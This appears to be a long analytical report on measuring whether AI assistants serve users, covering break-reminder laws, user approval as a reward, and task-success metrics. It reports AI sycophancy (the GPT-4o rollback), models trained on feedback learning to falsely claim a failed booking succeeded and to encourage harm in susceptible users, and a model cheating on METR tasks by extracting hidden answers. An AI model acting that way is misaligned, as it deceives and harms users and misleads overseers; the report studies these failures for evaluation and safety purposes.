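Even a good trial of whether break reminders shorten sessions would measure only time spent. A reminder that ended a session would count as a success whether it interrupted a student halfway through an algebra problem or got a tired 15-year-old to go to bed. Finding out whether people are better off for stopping would take trials that measure wellbeing.

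### TikTok's time prompts

Some evidence on total use comes from social media. By default, TikTok shows teenagers a prompt after 60 minutes on the app in a day. Documents from a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky, which became public in October 2024, describe the company's own test of this tool. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that teenagers spent about 108.5 minutes a day on the app before the tool and roughly 107 minutes with it, a fall of about 1.4 per cent.

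The effect on teenagers who saw the prompt was probably somewhat larger, because the average also includes teenagers who never reached 60 minutes. If two-thirds of teenagers reached 60 minutes, their use would have fallen by a little over two minutes. This is still very small for a prompt that appears when the average user has another 45 minutes to go.

TikTok's result also shows that the share of people who close an app within five minutes of a prompt can be misleading. Many people open TikTok for only a few minutes at a time, so many would close it within five minutes of any prompt. TikTok could have published that share as a success, even though daily use had barely changed.

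According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the lawsuit says that TikTok judged the tool by three measures, none of which was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". The lawsuit also alleges that TikTok planned to revisit the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10 per cent, or about 11 minutes a day. According to the filing, as quoted by Louisville Public Media (2024), use fell by much less than the company had expected and approved as acceptable, and TikTok didn't redesign the tool to make it more effective.

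These are a plaintiff's allegations, based on documents the plaintiff selected. The filing calls the test an experiment, but OPB describes a comparison of use before and after, so it is unclear whether TikTok had a control group. Reminders might also work better in an assistant than in a video feed, because a ChatGPT user already has to decide whether to write another message, while TikTok's next video starts with almost no effort from the viewer.

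On the other hand, ChatGPT's reminders have less room to reduce average use. TikTok's prompt appears well below the average teenager's daily use, while ChatGPT's appears at 90 minutes, six times the average. If one teenager in twenty reached that mark on a given day, and the reminder shortened each of those sessions by ten minutes, average daily use would fall by 30 seconds. The reminder could therefore help the few who see it without noticeably changing the average.

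### What the law requires

California and New York require reminders from companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a personal relationship with a user. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Their December 2025 draft included a reminder to pause.

| Law | Who receives the reminder | When | What it has to contain |
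|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users whom the company knows to be minors | At least every three hours of continuing conversation | A suggestion to take a break, and a statement that the chatbot is artificial and not human |
| New York | All users | At the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues | A statement that the user isn't communicating with a human |
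| China, draft of December 2025 | All users | After two hours of continuous use | A suggestion to pause |

Chinese regulators proposed the two-hour interval in a draft, and the current requirement may differ because a draft can change before it becomes law.

The laws address different problems. New York's reminder addresses only users' confusion or forgetfulness about what they are talking to, and doesn't mention taking a break. The Chinese draft's two-hour reminder addresses time spent. California's covers both but applies only to users the company knows are minors. The accuracy of age checks therefore matters legally, because a 13-year-old whom a company mistakes for an adult may get no reminder.

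For teenagers who chat continuously, OpenAI's 90-minute rule is stricter than California's interval. It is unclear whether either state's law covers ordinary use of ChatGPT, because both exclude some systems meant for purposes such as customer service, and some people use a general assistant to learn spreadsheets while others confide in it.

All three texts require a reminder to appear but don't require it to have any effect, so a company complies even if every user clicks past it. Lawmakers could make these rules more useful by also requiring large companies to publish the results of a randomised comparison, which would show whether three hours, two hours or 90 minutes makes any difference.

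### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

Users can dismiss a suggestion to take a break with a click. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human could do more harm, because some people use chatbots for company they can't find elsewhere. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that such reminders may hurt isolated users. Someone who has just told a chatbot about a bereavement probably already knows that it is a program. Reminding them might make them feel more alone, or stop them confiding in the chatbot when they have nobody else to tell.

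The case for these reminders is strongest when users may be mistaken about what the chatbot is. Children may find it harder than adults to keep in mind that a fluent and affectionate character has no life outside the app. Adults can also stop recognising this over weeks of conversation, particularly if they are becoming delusional. The reminders can also be defended on grounds of honesty, because a company that gives its chatbot a warm personality ought to be clear about what it is selling, whether or not the notice changes anyone's behaviour.

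These arguments mostly concern different people, so a single rule for everyone will suit some of them badly. The objection applies most strongly to New York's law, which covers isolated adults and requires the chatbot to repeat the statement as long as they keep talking. It applies less to a notice at the start of a conversation, before the user has said anything painful. It hardly applies to a plain break reminder, which doesn't need to mention what the chatbot is.

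A trial could measure how often the harm occurs by comparing a plain break reminder with one that adds the statement about AI, looking separately at users who report being lonely. Timing probably matters as much as wording. A three-hour timer works the same way whether the user is fixing a spreadsheet or describing suicidal thoughts, and in the second case it would be better for the reminder to include a crisis line number than to suggest a break.

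## Why is a user's approval of an answer not enough?

A new reward signal or launch criterion can change what an assistant writes, while a break reminder can't. The easiest replacement for an engagement metric is an approval signal, which records a user's immediate judgment of an answer, such as a thumbs-up or a preference between two replies. Approval measures usefulness better than a message count does, since someone whose spreadsheet formula keeps failing probably won't press thumbs-up.

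The main risk is sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that the facts don't justify. People may like an answer because it is right or because it tells them they are right, and a thumbs-up looks the same in both cases.

### The case for approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons user feedback appeals to developers. Users give it for free, while raters cost money. It continues as long as people use the product, and it could let an assistant adapt to each person. Users also know things that a hired rater doesn't. For example, a rater comparing two draft emails to a landlord doesn't know how the landlord reacted to the last one.

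Relying on approval also respects people's own view of what they want. A company that overrides its users' judgments must rely on its own idea of what is good for them, which may be wrong or self-serving. If an adult prefers blunt one-line answers, it's hard to see why a company should decide that three paragraphs would serve them better.

These arguments are strongest when the user can check the answer on the spot. Even Anderson and colleagues, who want assistants trained for longer-term benefit, accept that preference training works well for following instructions, explaining clearly and producing working code. For example, a user can see whether a spreadsheet formula fills the column or returns an error, however flattering the answer is.

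### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million.

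OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update to ChatGPT combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including fresher data and changes to memory. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

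A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward from users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up a share w of the total weight, the flattering answer leads by

0.4w − 0.2(1 − w) = 0.6w − 0.2

which is positive once w is above one third. Up to that point training favours honesty, and beyond it training favours flattery, although no individual score has changed. OpenAI published neither its weights nor a comparison with the same model trained without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

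OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no launch test for it. It released the model despite the testers' unease because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

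So OpenAI used approval twice, first as a reward and then as a reason to release the model. If training has pushed a model towards answers that people like for bad reasons, the model will still do well on a test of whether people like its answers. To catch a flaw in the reward, a launch test has to measure something the reward doesn't.

OpenAI knew by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. User feedback was among the information OpenAI monitored that weekend, so users' opinions may have helped expose the problem as well as cause it. People can dislike a model that praises everything and still give a thumbs-up to the replies that praise them.

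OpenAI then changed how it decides on releases. It undertook to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let some users opt in to an early trial of some new models.

OpenAI said less about the reward. In its first account, it admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't explain how it would measure this, and it didn't promise in either account to stop using thumbs ratings in training.

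### Do people give flattering answers better ratings?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

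The table shows how people who received endorsement differed from people who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

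Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live chat, they also said they were 13 per cent more likely to use the model again for similar questions. When participants wrote to the other person after the imagined disputes, 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an endorsing one.

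Participants also rated the same reply lower when it was labelled as AI than when it was labelled as human, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much with either label. A low rating therefore doesn't show that users have discounted the advice.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint) is weaker evidence about honest advice, because it had no neutral condition. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The second version would condemn even people who had done nothing wrong, and they would have good reason to rate it low. The imagined disputes are better evidence, because a crowd had independently judged the behaviour wrong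 and participants still preferred to hear that it was fine. All three experiments measured what people said or wrote just after the exchange, and nobody checked whether anyone later apologised.

Sycophancy was already common before OpenAI's April 2025 update, which the company withdrew. Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models 2,000 forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The GPT-4o version they tested dates from November 2024, five months before the update. Because the tests were run in 2025, the 51 per cent figure doesn't describe current assistants.

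### How users rated harmful conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in real conversations with Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They studied what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs or act against their values. For example, Claude might agree that a user's colleagues are spying on them, declare a partner "toxic", or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged. A Claude model rated this risk in each conversation on a scale from none to severe.

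Severe cases were rare among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic estimates they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But the risk varied a lot by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. Software development came up in roughly 40 per cent of all conversations, so a company that averages approval over every subject could get a reassuring figure that mostly reflects coding and similar work.

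To find out how users felt about these conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in such conversations with the average for the whole sample.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
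| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The last two rows don't show that people change their minds after acting on bad advice, because the two columns describe different sets of conversations rather than the same people over time. The classifier also identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". People who express regret about following advice tend to rate it badly, so the method itself accounts for part of the fall in ratings.

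Some users came to believe in conspiracies that Claude had confirmed, and acted on those beliefs by ending relationships or confronting people. Most of them continued to express belief rather than regret, and conversations of this kind had above-average ratings. Users can't mark an answer down for an error they haven't noticed, and asking them again a month later would help only if they had noticed it by then.

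These ratings can't show why people liked the conversations. Users who choose to rate may differ from those who don't, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so someone might have pressed thumbs-up out of gratitude for hours of company. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning replies at random. Their experiments and the Claude data both suggest that people tend to reward answers that agree with them, and this conclusion is more likely to be right because the two sources have different weaknesses.

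Sharma and colleagues also tested whether this preference carries over into training. They took a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers. Choosing from more replies didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. So the reward model didn't discourage such answers, but it didn't strongly favour them either, although users' thumbs-up ratings might have led us to expect that it would. The automated grader was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect.

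### What happens when approval becomes the reward?

In 2024 experiments, Williams and colleagues trained a model directly on ratings from simulated users, played by language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training then made replies like the well-rated ones more likely. The method needs only one rated reply per prompt, which suits real products because users rarely see two replies to the same prompt.

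In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, modelled on therapy, users described urges towards drug use, theft or violence and rewarded the model for encouraging them, which it learned to do. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

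The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having as few as 2 per cent of users reward harmful encouragement. Those users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to use these hints, giving those users harmful encouragement and the others appropriate advice.

We can see why with some invented numbers. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 0.6 and lowers anyone else's by 0.4. Encouraging everyone would change the average rating by

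0.02 × 0.6 − 0.98 × 0.4 = −0.38

so training would discourage it. Encouraging only the susceptible 2 per cent would raise the average by 0.012. That is a tiny gain, but no other policy in this example does better, so training would push towards it. If an A/B test were large enough to detect the change, the model would look slightly improved.

This experiment shows that averaging over many sensible users doesn't protect the few who aren't, as long as the model can tell them apart. But it is old by the standards of the field, and it was artificial. The researchers decided that some users would reward harm and planted the clues that identified them, so we can't infer from it how many real users are like this or whether a current model would learn to target them.

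The best evidence from real users is Meta's work with the "Love" reaction, which produced an assistant that received more hearts but was less helpful and kept saying goodbye. How Han and colleagues built the reward helps to explain this. They trained a model on a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the latest message and reply, and whether the user had left a heart. Because users rarely leave hearts, the researchers raised the share of examples with one to 10 per cent, about a hundred times the natural rate.

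Each example contained a single reply, so the data didn't show which of two replies to the same message a user would prefer. The model could predict hearts partly by recognising the end of a chat, without learning what makes a reply good. Hearts also clustered in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, where users usually can't test an answer as they can a formula.

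Unwanted goodbyes are easy to spot, but a model that had learned to side with users in their quarrels would be harder to detect, because each reply might look reasonable to someone who had heard only the user's account.

### Can other signals keep approval in check?

OpenAI and Meta both combined users' approval with other rewards. This can work if approval has a small enough weight, although even the lower of Meta's two weights made answers somewhat less helpful. A developer can't find the right weight from approval alone, so it needs another measure of whether answers are good.

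More safety training may not be enough. Williams and colleagues found that mixing safety examples into the training data reduced harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard sycophancy tests. The tests that OpenAI added after April 2025 should detect a model that flatters everyone, but they would have to include conversations with users who seem vulnerable to detect one that flatters only some people.

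A developer could also use approval only in subjects where it is reliable, counting a thumbs-up for code but ignoring one for relationship advice, but some conversations mix subjects. A user might ask for help with a spreadsheet and mention that a colleague keeps sabotaging it. A single thumbs-up would then cover both the formula and whatever the assistant wrote about the colleague.

Some practical tasks are also harder to check than they look. Booking a ticket has a definite result, but in the simulated version the user saw only the assistant's report of it. Likewise, whenever an assistant works out of sight, users can approve of its account of what it did without knowing whether that account is true.

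Approval may also become less informative as assistants improve, because better models produce fewer of the clear failures that a thumbs-down is most useful for identifying. Sharma and colleagues suggest this drop in failures as one possible reason disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. If they are right, a growing share of ratings now concerns the personal subjects where approval is least reliable.

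The argument from respect for users also applies only to what is theirs to decide. When a user asks about a dispute with a flatmate, a sycophantic answer harms the flatmate too, who can't rate it. The user is entitled to decide whether to apologise, but their approval of the answer doesn't determine whether they owe an apology.

Ignoring approval in personal conversations would still be a mistake. Users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold, as Anderson and colleagues point out. They distinguish reassurance from endorsement, since a good friend can comfort someone without agreeing that they were in the right. Users are good judges of whether they feel comforted, but a thumbs-up doesn't show whether they are responding to the comfort or the agreement.

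Developers could separate users' approval of an answer's tone from their approval of its advice by showing them pairs of replies that give the same advice in different tones. Cheng and colleagues did something similar by having GPT-4o rewrite replies in a warmer style without changing the content, and found that the style made no significant difference to how participants judged the dispute. Developers could use users' choices within such pairs to train an assistant's tone, and use some other standard to decide what advice it gives.

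## Can it be known whether the user's task was done?

Users can approve of an answer that failed them, so a developer who wants to reward task success needs a way other than user approval to tell whether the task was done. This is difficult because users rarely state their whole goal, and the result often appears outside the conversation. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula may need it for a budget, but the developer has a record of only the request and the formula.

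Developers have four main ways to measure task success, and each tends to go wrong in its own way.

| Measure | What it records | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Whether the result passes a test, for example that code runs correctly or a booking exists | Failing a correct result, or passing one that the assistant got by cheating |
| User's report | Whether the user says the assistant helped | Users misjudge how much it helped |
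| Judge model | Another language model's assessment of the conversation | Mistaking a pleasant conversation for a successful one |
| Behaviour | Whether the user leaves, rephrases or returns with the same problem | Counting people who gave up as successes |

### Automatic checks

Automatic checks are most common in programming. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that AI companies long used to compare their models, is based on real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code and writes a change. The change must then pass all of a set of hidden tests, which check that it fixes the problem and that everything else still works. Flattery can't improve the score because no person rates the result.

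But the tests can be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent), or about one in six of the full set.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was tests that were too narrow. For example, one problem's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Another 18.8 per cent had tests that were too broad. In one case, the description covers a single bug but the tests cover three, because the original fix dealt with all three.

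OpenAI audited only problems that its model tended to fail, so the audit was well suited to finding tests that reject correct work but gives little evidence of how often tests accept bad work. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could recall some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, so a pass may partly reflect memory. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

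A model can also pass a check without doing the task. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests.

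The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts.

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Its usual rule may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. But copying the expected answer from a hidden file doesn't help a user who needs working software. The two lower estimates also depend on METR noticing the cheating, since an undetected cheat counts as a success.

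Outside coding tasks, a program can check whether a booking exists in an airline's database, but it can't tell whether the user meant this Friday or next unless somebody has recorded that. There is no database to check when someone asks for help preparing for a difficult conversation with their boss.

### What users report

Asking users whether an assistant helped can be done for any subject, and users know their own goals. But judging how much it helped means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and people can be bad at this even in their own profession.

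*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

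The developers misjudged how AI affected the time their tasks took, which is harder to observe than the time itself because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. The trial doesn't show that people can't report basic facts about their work, since it used the times that the developers reported for each task. Task success as a standard also doesn't account for a slowdown, because a task finished with AI counts as a success even if it would have taken less time without it.

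The slowdown itself is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. With AI, tasks took 18 per cent less time for the ten developers from the first trial and 4 per cent less for the 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals include no change. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because 30 to 50 per cent of developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It now believes AI tools probably speed such developers up. The developers' mistaken belief in the first trial is still a reason to be careful with surveys.

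Beginners may find it even harder to judge whether an assistant helped. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to improve two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to work on each program with a chatbot. The chatbot supported their mistaken ideas on one program and corrected them on the other.

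Students improved by an average of 49 points with the correcting chatbot and 5 with the agreeable one, on a scale where 0 is the faulty program and 100 is the program with all four errors fixed. Yet although they could display their program's performance while they worked, they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71 per cent noticed no difference between them.

The study was small, its results varied widely between students, and the researchers had built the agreeable chatbot to go along with mistakes, so it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary assistants mislead beginners. But it shows that a company could ask users whether its chatbot was helpful and miss a large difference in how well they did.

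### Models that judge the conversation

Most users don't answer surveys, so companies often have a second language model, called a judge model, grade conversations. This is cheap enough to do for every conversation, but the judge's instructions can confuse task success with the user's mood. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), which concerns coding agents, the judge model is instructed to rate the user's satisfaction. It has to consider whether the problem was solved, but also the user's tone and any gratitude or frustration. A conversation with a polite user whose program is broken might therefore get the same grade as one with a rude user whose program works.

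Satisfaction can be a very poor guide to success. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested this at Amazon with customer-service agents for shops and airlines. Language models played the customers, and the researchers judged task success mainly by checking the company's database. Three people then rated 150 of the conversations for satisfaction. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5 per cent had failed, compared with 57.3 per cent of all 150. Their ratings therefore provided no useful information about whether the task had been done.

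A real customer would eventually notice that a refund hadn't arrived, which a simulated one can't do. But a survey that appears as soon as the chat ends would reach real customers before they noticed.

Judge models did better when they had more information. Bodhwani and colleagues tested two kinds of judge on a larger set of conversations, 40.2 per cent of which had failed.

| What the judge received | Share of approved conversations that had failed |
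|---|---|
| The conversation alone, to rate how it felt as a customer | 32.7% |
| The conversation, the customer's goal and the agent's actions, to rate service and whether the task was resolved | 20.0% |

Bodhwani and colleagues attribute a judge's reliability to the evidence it receives. But these two judges also had different instructions, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra evidence.

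The better-informed judge ranked 25 versions of the agents in almost the same order as the checks did, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two versions had success rates within ten percentage points of each other, it ranked the worse one higher 31 per cent of the time. Companies deciding whether to release an update are often comparing two versions that are about equally good, and this judge would be much less useful for that than for catching a broken update.

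People also find it hard to judge a user's satisfaction from a transcript. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators picked which of two dialogues the user would find more satisfying, or rated them about the same. Two annotators agreed with each other only 47.4 per cent of the time, while annotators and judge models agreed 59.0 per cent. If the people are mostly guessing, their agreement with each other is a poor benchmark for a judge model.

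Judges appear to match users' satisfaction much more closely on averages than on single replies. *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of 0.95 between judges' scores and users' satisfaction after averaging both over each type of request. For single replies, *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) reports correlations of 0.13 to 0.21 between ordinary judges' scores and users' own ratings. A judge with a memory of the user reached 0.36, which accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in ratings.

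Even a judge that is often wrong about individual conversations can help a company find the kinds of request its assistant handles badly. Training uses scores for individual replies. If the judge's errors are random, they mostly cancel out over many examples and only slow training down. But if the judge consistently scores confident or friendly replies too highly, the assistant will learn to write them whether or not they help.

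### What does it mean when a user leaves?

A company can also infer success from what users do. Someone who rephrases a request probably didn't get what they wanted the first time. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) finds that a model can detect dissatisfaction from the user's next message "to some extent", judged against users' own reports. Training on such messages is less promising. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that using the messages' content improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

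Both satisfied users and users who give up often send no further message. Search engines face the same ambiguity when people leave without clicking on a result. Researchers call it "good abandonment" when the results page itself gave people what they needed. According to *Why Don't You Click* (2021), earlier research found that much abandonment is good, especially on phones. An assistant's reply is usually meant to be the complete answer, so good abandonment is probably common with assistants too.

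For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft asked trained judges to review search sessions, including video recordings, and label 6,904 queries. The judges found that 53.2 per cent of the 1,895 queries that users abandoned had succeeded, while 6.5 per cent of those that led to a click had failed. The researchers deliberately included extra sessions that were hard to interpret, so these rates don't apply to search in general. Within the sample, assuming that every abandoned query failed would be wrong for 1,008 of them, and assuming that every one succeeded would be wrong for 887.

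The researchers then trained a model to tell success from failure using how long people stayed on the page, how much they scrolled and whether they rephrased the query. A long stay suggests success if the user scrolls little and moves on, but difficulty if they scan the whole page and search again. On abandoned queries, the model had a balanced accuracy of 0.68, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it identified correctly. Guessing would give 0.5, and an older rule scored 0.45.

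Microsoft now has a rough version of the task measure that Bing's team lacked in 2012. It has already changed how the company interprets its experiments. In one, clicks improved but good abandonment fell, and the combined measure showed no significant gain, so the team investigated further instead of releasing the change. Hwang and colleagues use the measure alongside others. Nobody asked the searchers what they wanted, so it still depends on judges' guesses.

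### A success rate that rises when people give up

Counting silence as success is much simpler, but a worked example shows how badly it can mislead. Suppose that an assistant has 1,000 conversations and solves the user's problem in 700. Of the users whose problem it solves, 90 per cent leave silently. So do 50 per cent of the others. The company counts

630 + 150 = 780

successes, a rate of 78 per cent. Now suppose that the assistant becomes more tiresome to argue with, and 80 per cent of the users it fails give up silently. The company counts 630 + 240 = 870 successes, or 87 per cent, although the assistant hasn't solved a single extra problem.

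| Version | Problems solved | Unsolved users who leave silently | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 50% | 78% |
| More users give up | 70% | 80% | 87% |
| More problems solved | 80% | 50% | 82% |

In the last row, the assistant improves and solves another 100 problems, but the measure rises by only four percentage points, less than half the gain from discouraging people. If silence were the reward signal, training could push the assistant towards doing that.

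A company could detect the difference by reviewing a random sample of silent conversations. In the original version, the assistant solved the problem in 81 per cent of them. After more users gave up, that share would fall to 72 per cent, even though the headline figure rose.

### Resolution rates in customer service

Customer-service companies already charge by the number of requests counted as resolved. Intercom, which sells an AI agent called Fin, records a "confirmed resolution" when the customer indicates that the answer was satisfactory, for example by writing "That helped". It records an "assumed resolution" when the customer leaves without asking for further help. Intercom counts both kinds and bills the business for them. It reports that Fin's average resolution rate across its customers is 67 per cent.

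Assumed resolutions may make up most of the total. In a post on Intercom's forum, *How do you improve your confirmed resolution rate?* (2024), one customer reported a confirmed rate of 6 to 7 per cent and an assumed rate of nearly 60. After looking at conversations, the customer estimated that at least a third of the assumed resolutions were correct answers. By this rough estimate, Fin could have answered correctly in as few as 26 per cent of conversations, while its resolution rate was about 66 per cent. The confirmed rate alone would be far too low, since few people thank a bot.

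Confirmations can be wrong too. On the same forum, aestandante complained in *Is there a way to make FIN AI to not abruptly close* that customers who write "okay thanks" often have more to ask. Intercom's support staff replied that Fin can treat such a message as a confirmed resolution and close the conversation.

Businesses could learn more by checking whether the customer comes back with the same problem. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) says that Intercom deducts a resolution if the customer reopens the conversation, but asks whether anyone tracks customers who return by another route, such as by phone. A customer who takes their business elsewhere wouldn't appear in either count.

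Intercom has a financial interest in defining "resolved" generously, but the businesses that pay for Fin can read the transcripts and object. ChatGPT's users have no similar way to check, so if OpenAI published a resolution rate, outsiders would need to know how many of the conversations it counted as resolved were ones where the user just stopped replying.

### Which tasks are ready for training?

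Task success is already good enough to use as a reward when a program can inspect the result directly, the check covers what the user asked for, and the assistant can't tamper with the check. These conditions hold for much programming, mathematics problems with known answers, and actions that leave a record, such as changing a flight when the request specifies the date and price.

A test that accepts cheating does more harm than one that is too narrow. If a narrow test rejects every attempt at a problem, no attempt scores higher than the others, so the assistant learns little from that problem. When a test accepts a cheat, training reinforces it. Suppose that honest attempts at a coding task pass 40 per cent of the time and a shortcut passes 90 per cent. Training would push the assistant towards the shortcut, so its score would rise while it produced less working code.

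Developers who train on tests should therefore examine passes at least as carefully as failures. OpenAI's audit started from failures. That made sense for finding out why benchmark scores had stalled, but failures would be the wrong place to look for cheating.

The other three measures are better suited to checking a model than to training it. A judge model given the user's goal and the assistant's actions can catch a bad update before release. User reports are useful where people can quickly test the result, as with a formula. Silence is worth tracking if a company also reviews a sample of the conversations, but it shouldn't be used as a reward. For advice on relationships or careers, none of the four is reliable enough to train on.

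### When finishing the task leaves the user worse off

A perfect measure of task success could still reward an assistant for harming its users. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school mathematics students in Turkey. During practice sessions, one group used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group practised without AI. All three groups later took an exam without AI.

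| Group | Practice score compared with control | Exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | About the same |

If the task was to complete the practice problems, both versions were very successful. A developer who judged them by practice scores would correctly prefer GPT Tutor to GPT Base, but would also conclude that GPT Base was better than no AI, even though it left students less able to solve problems on their own.

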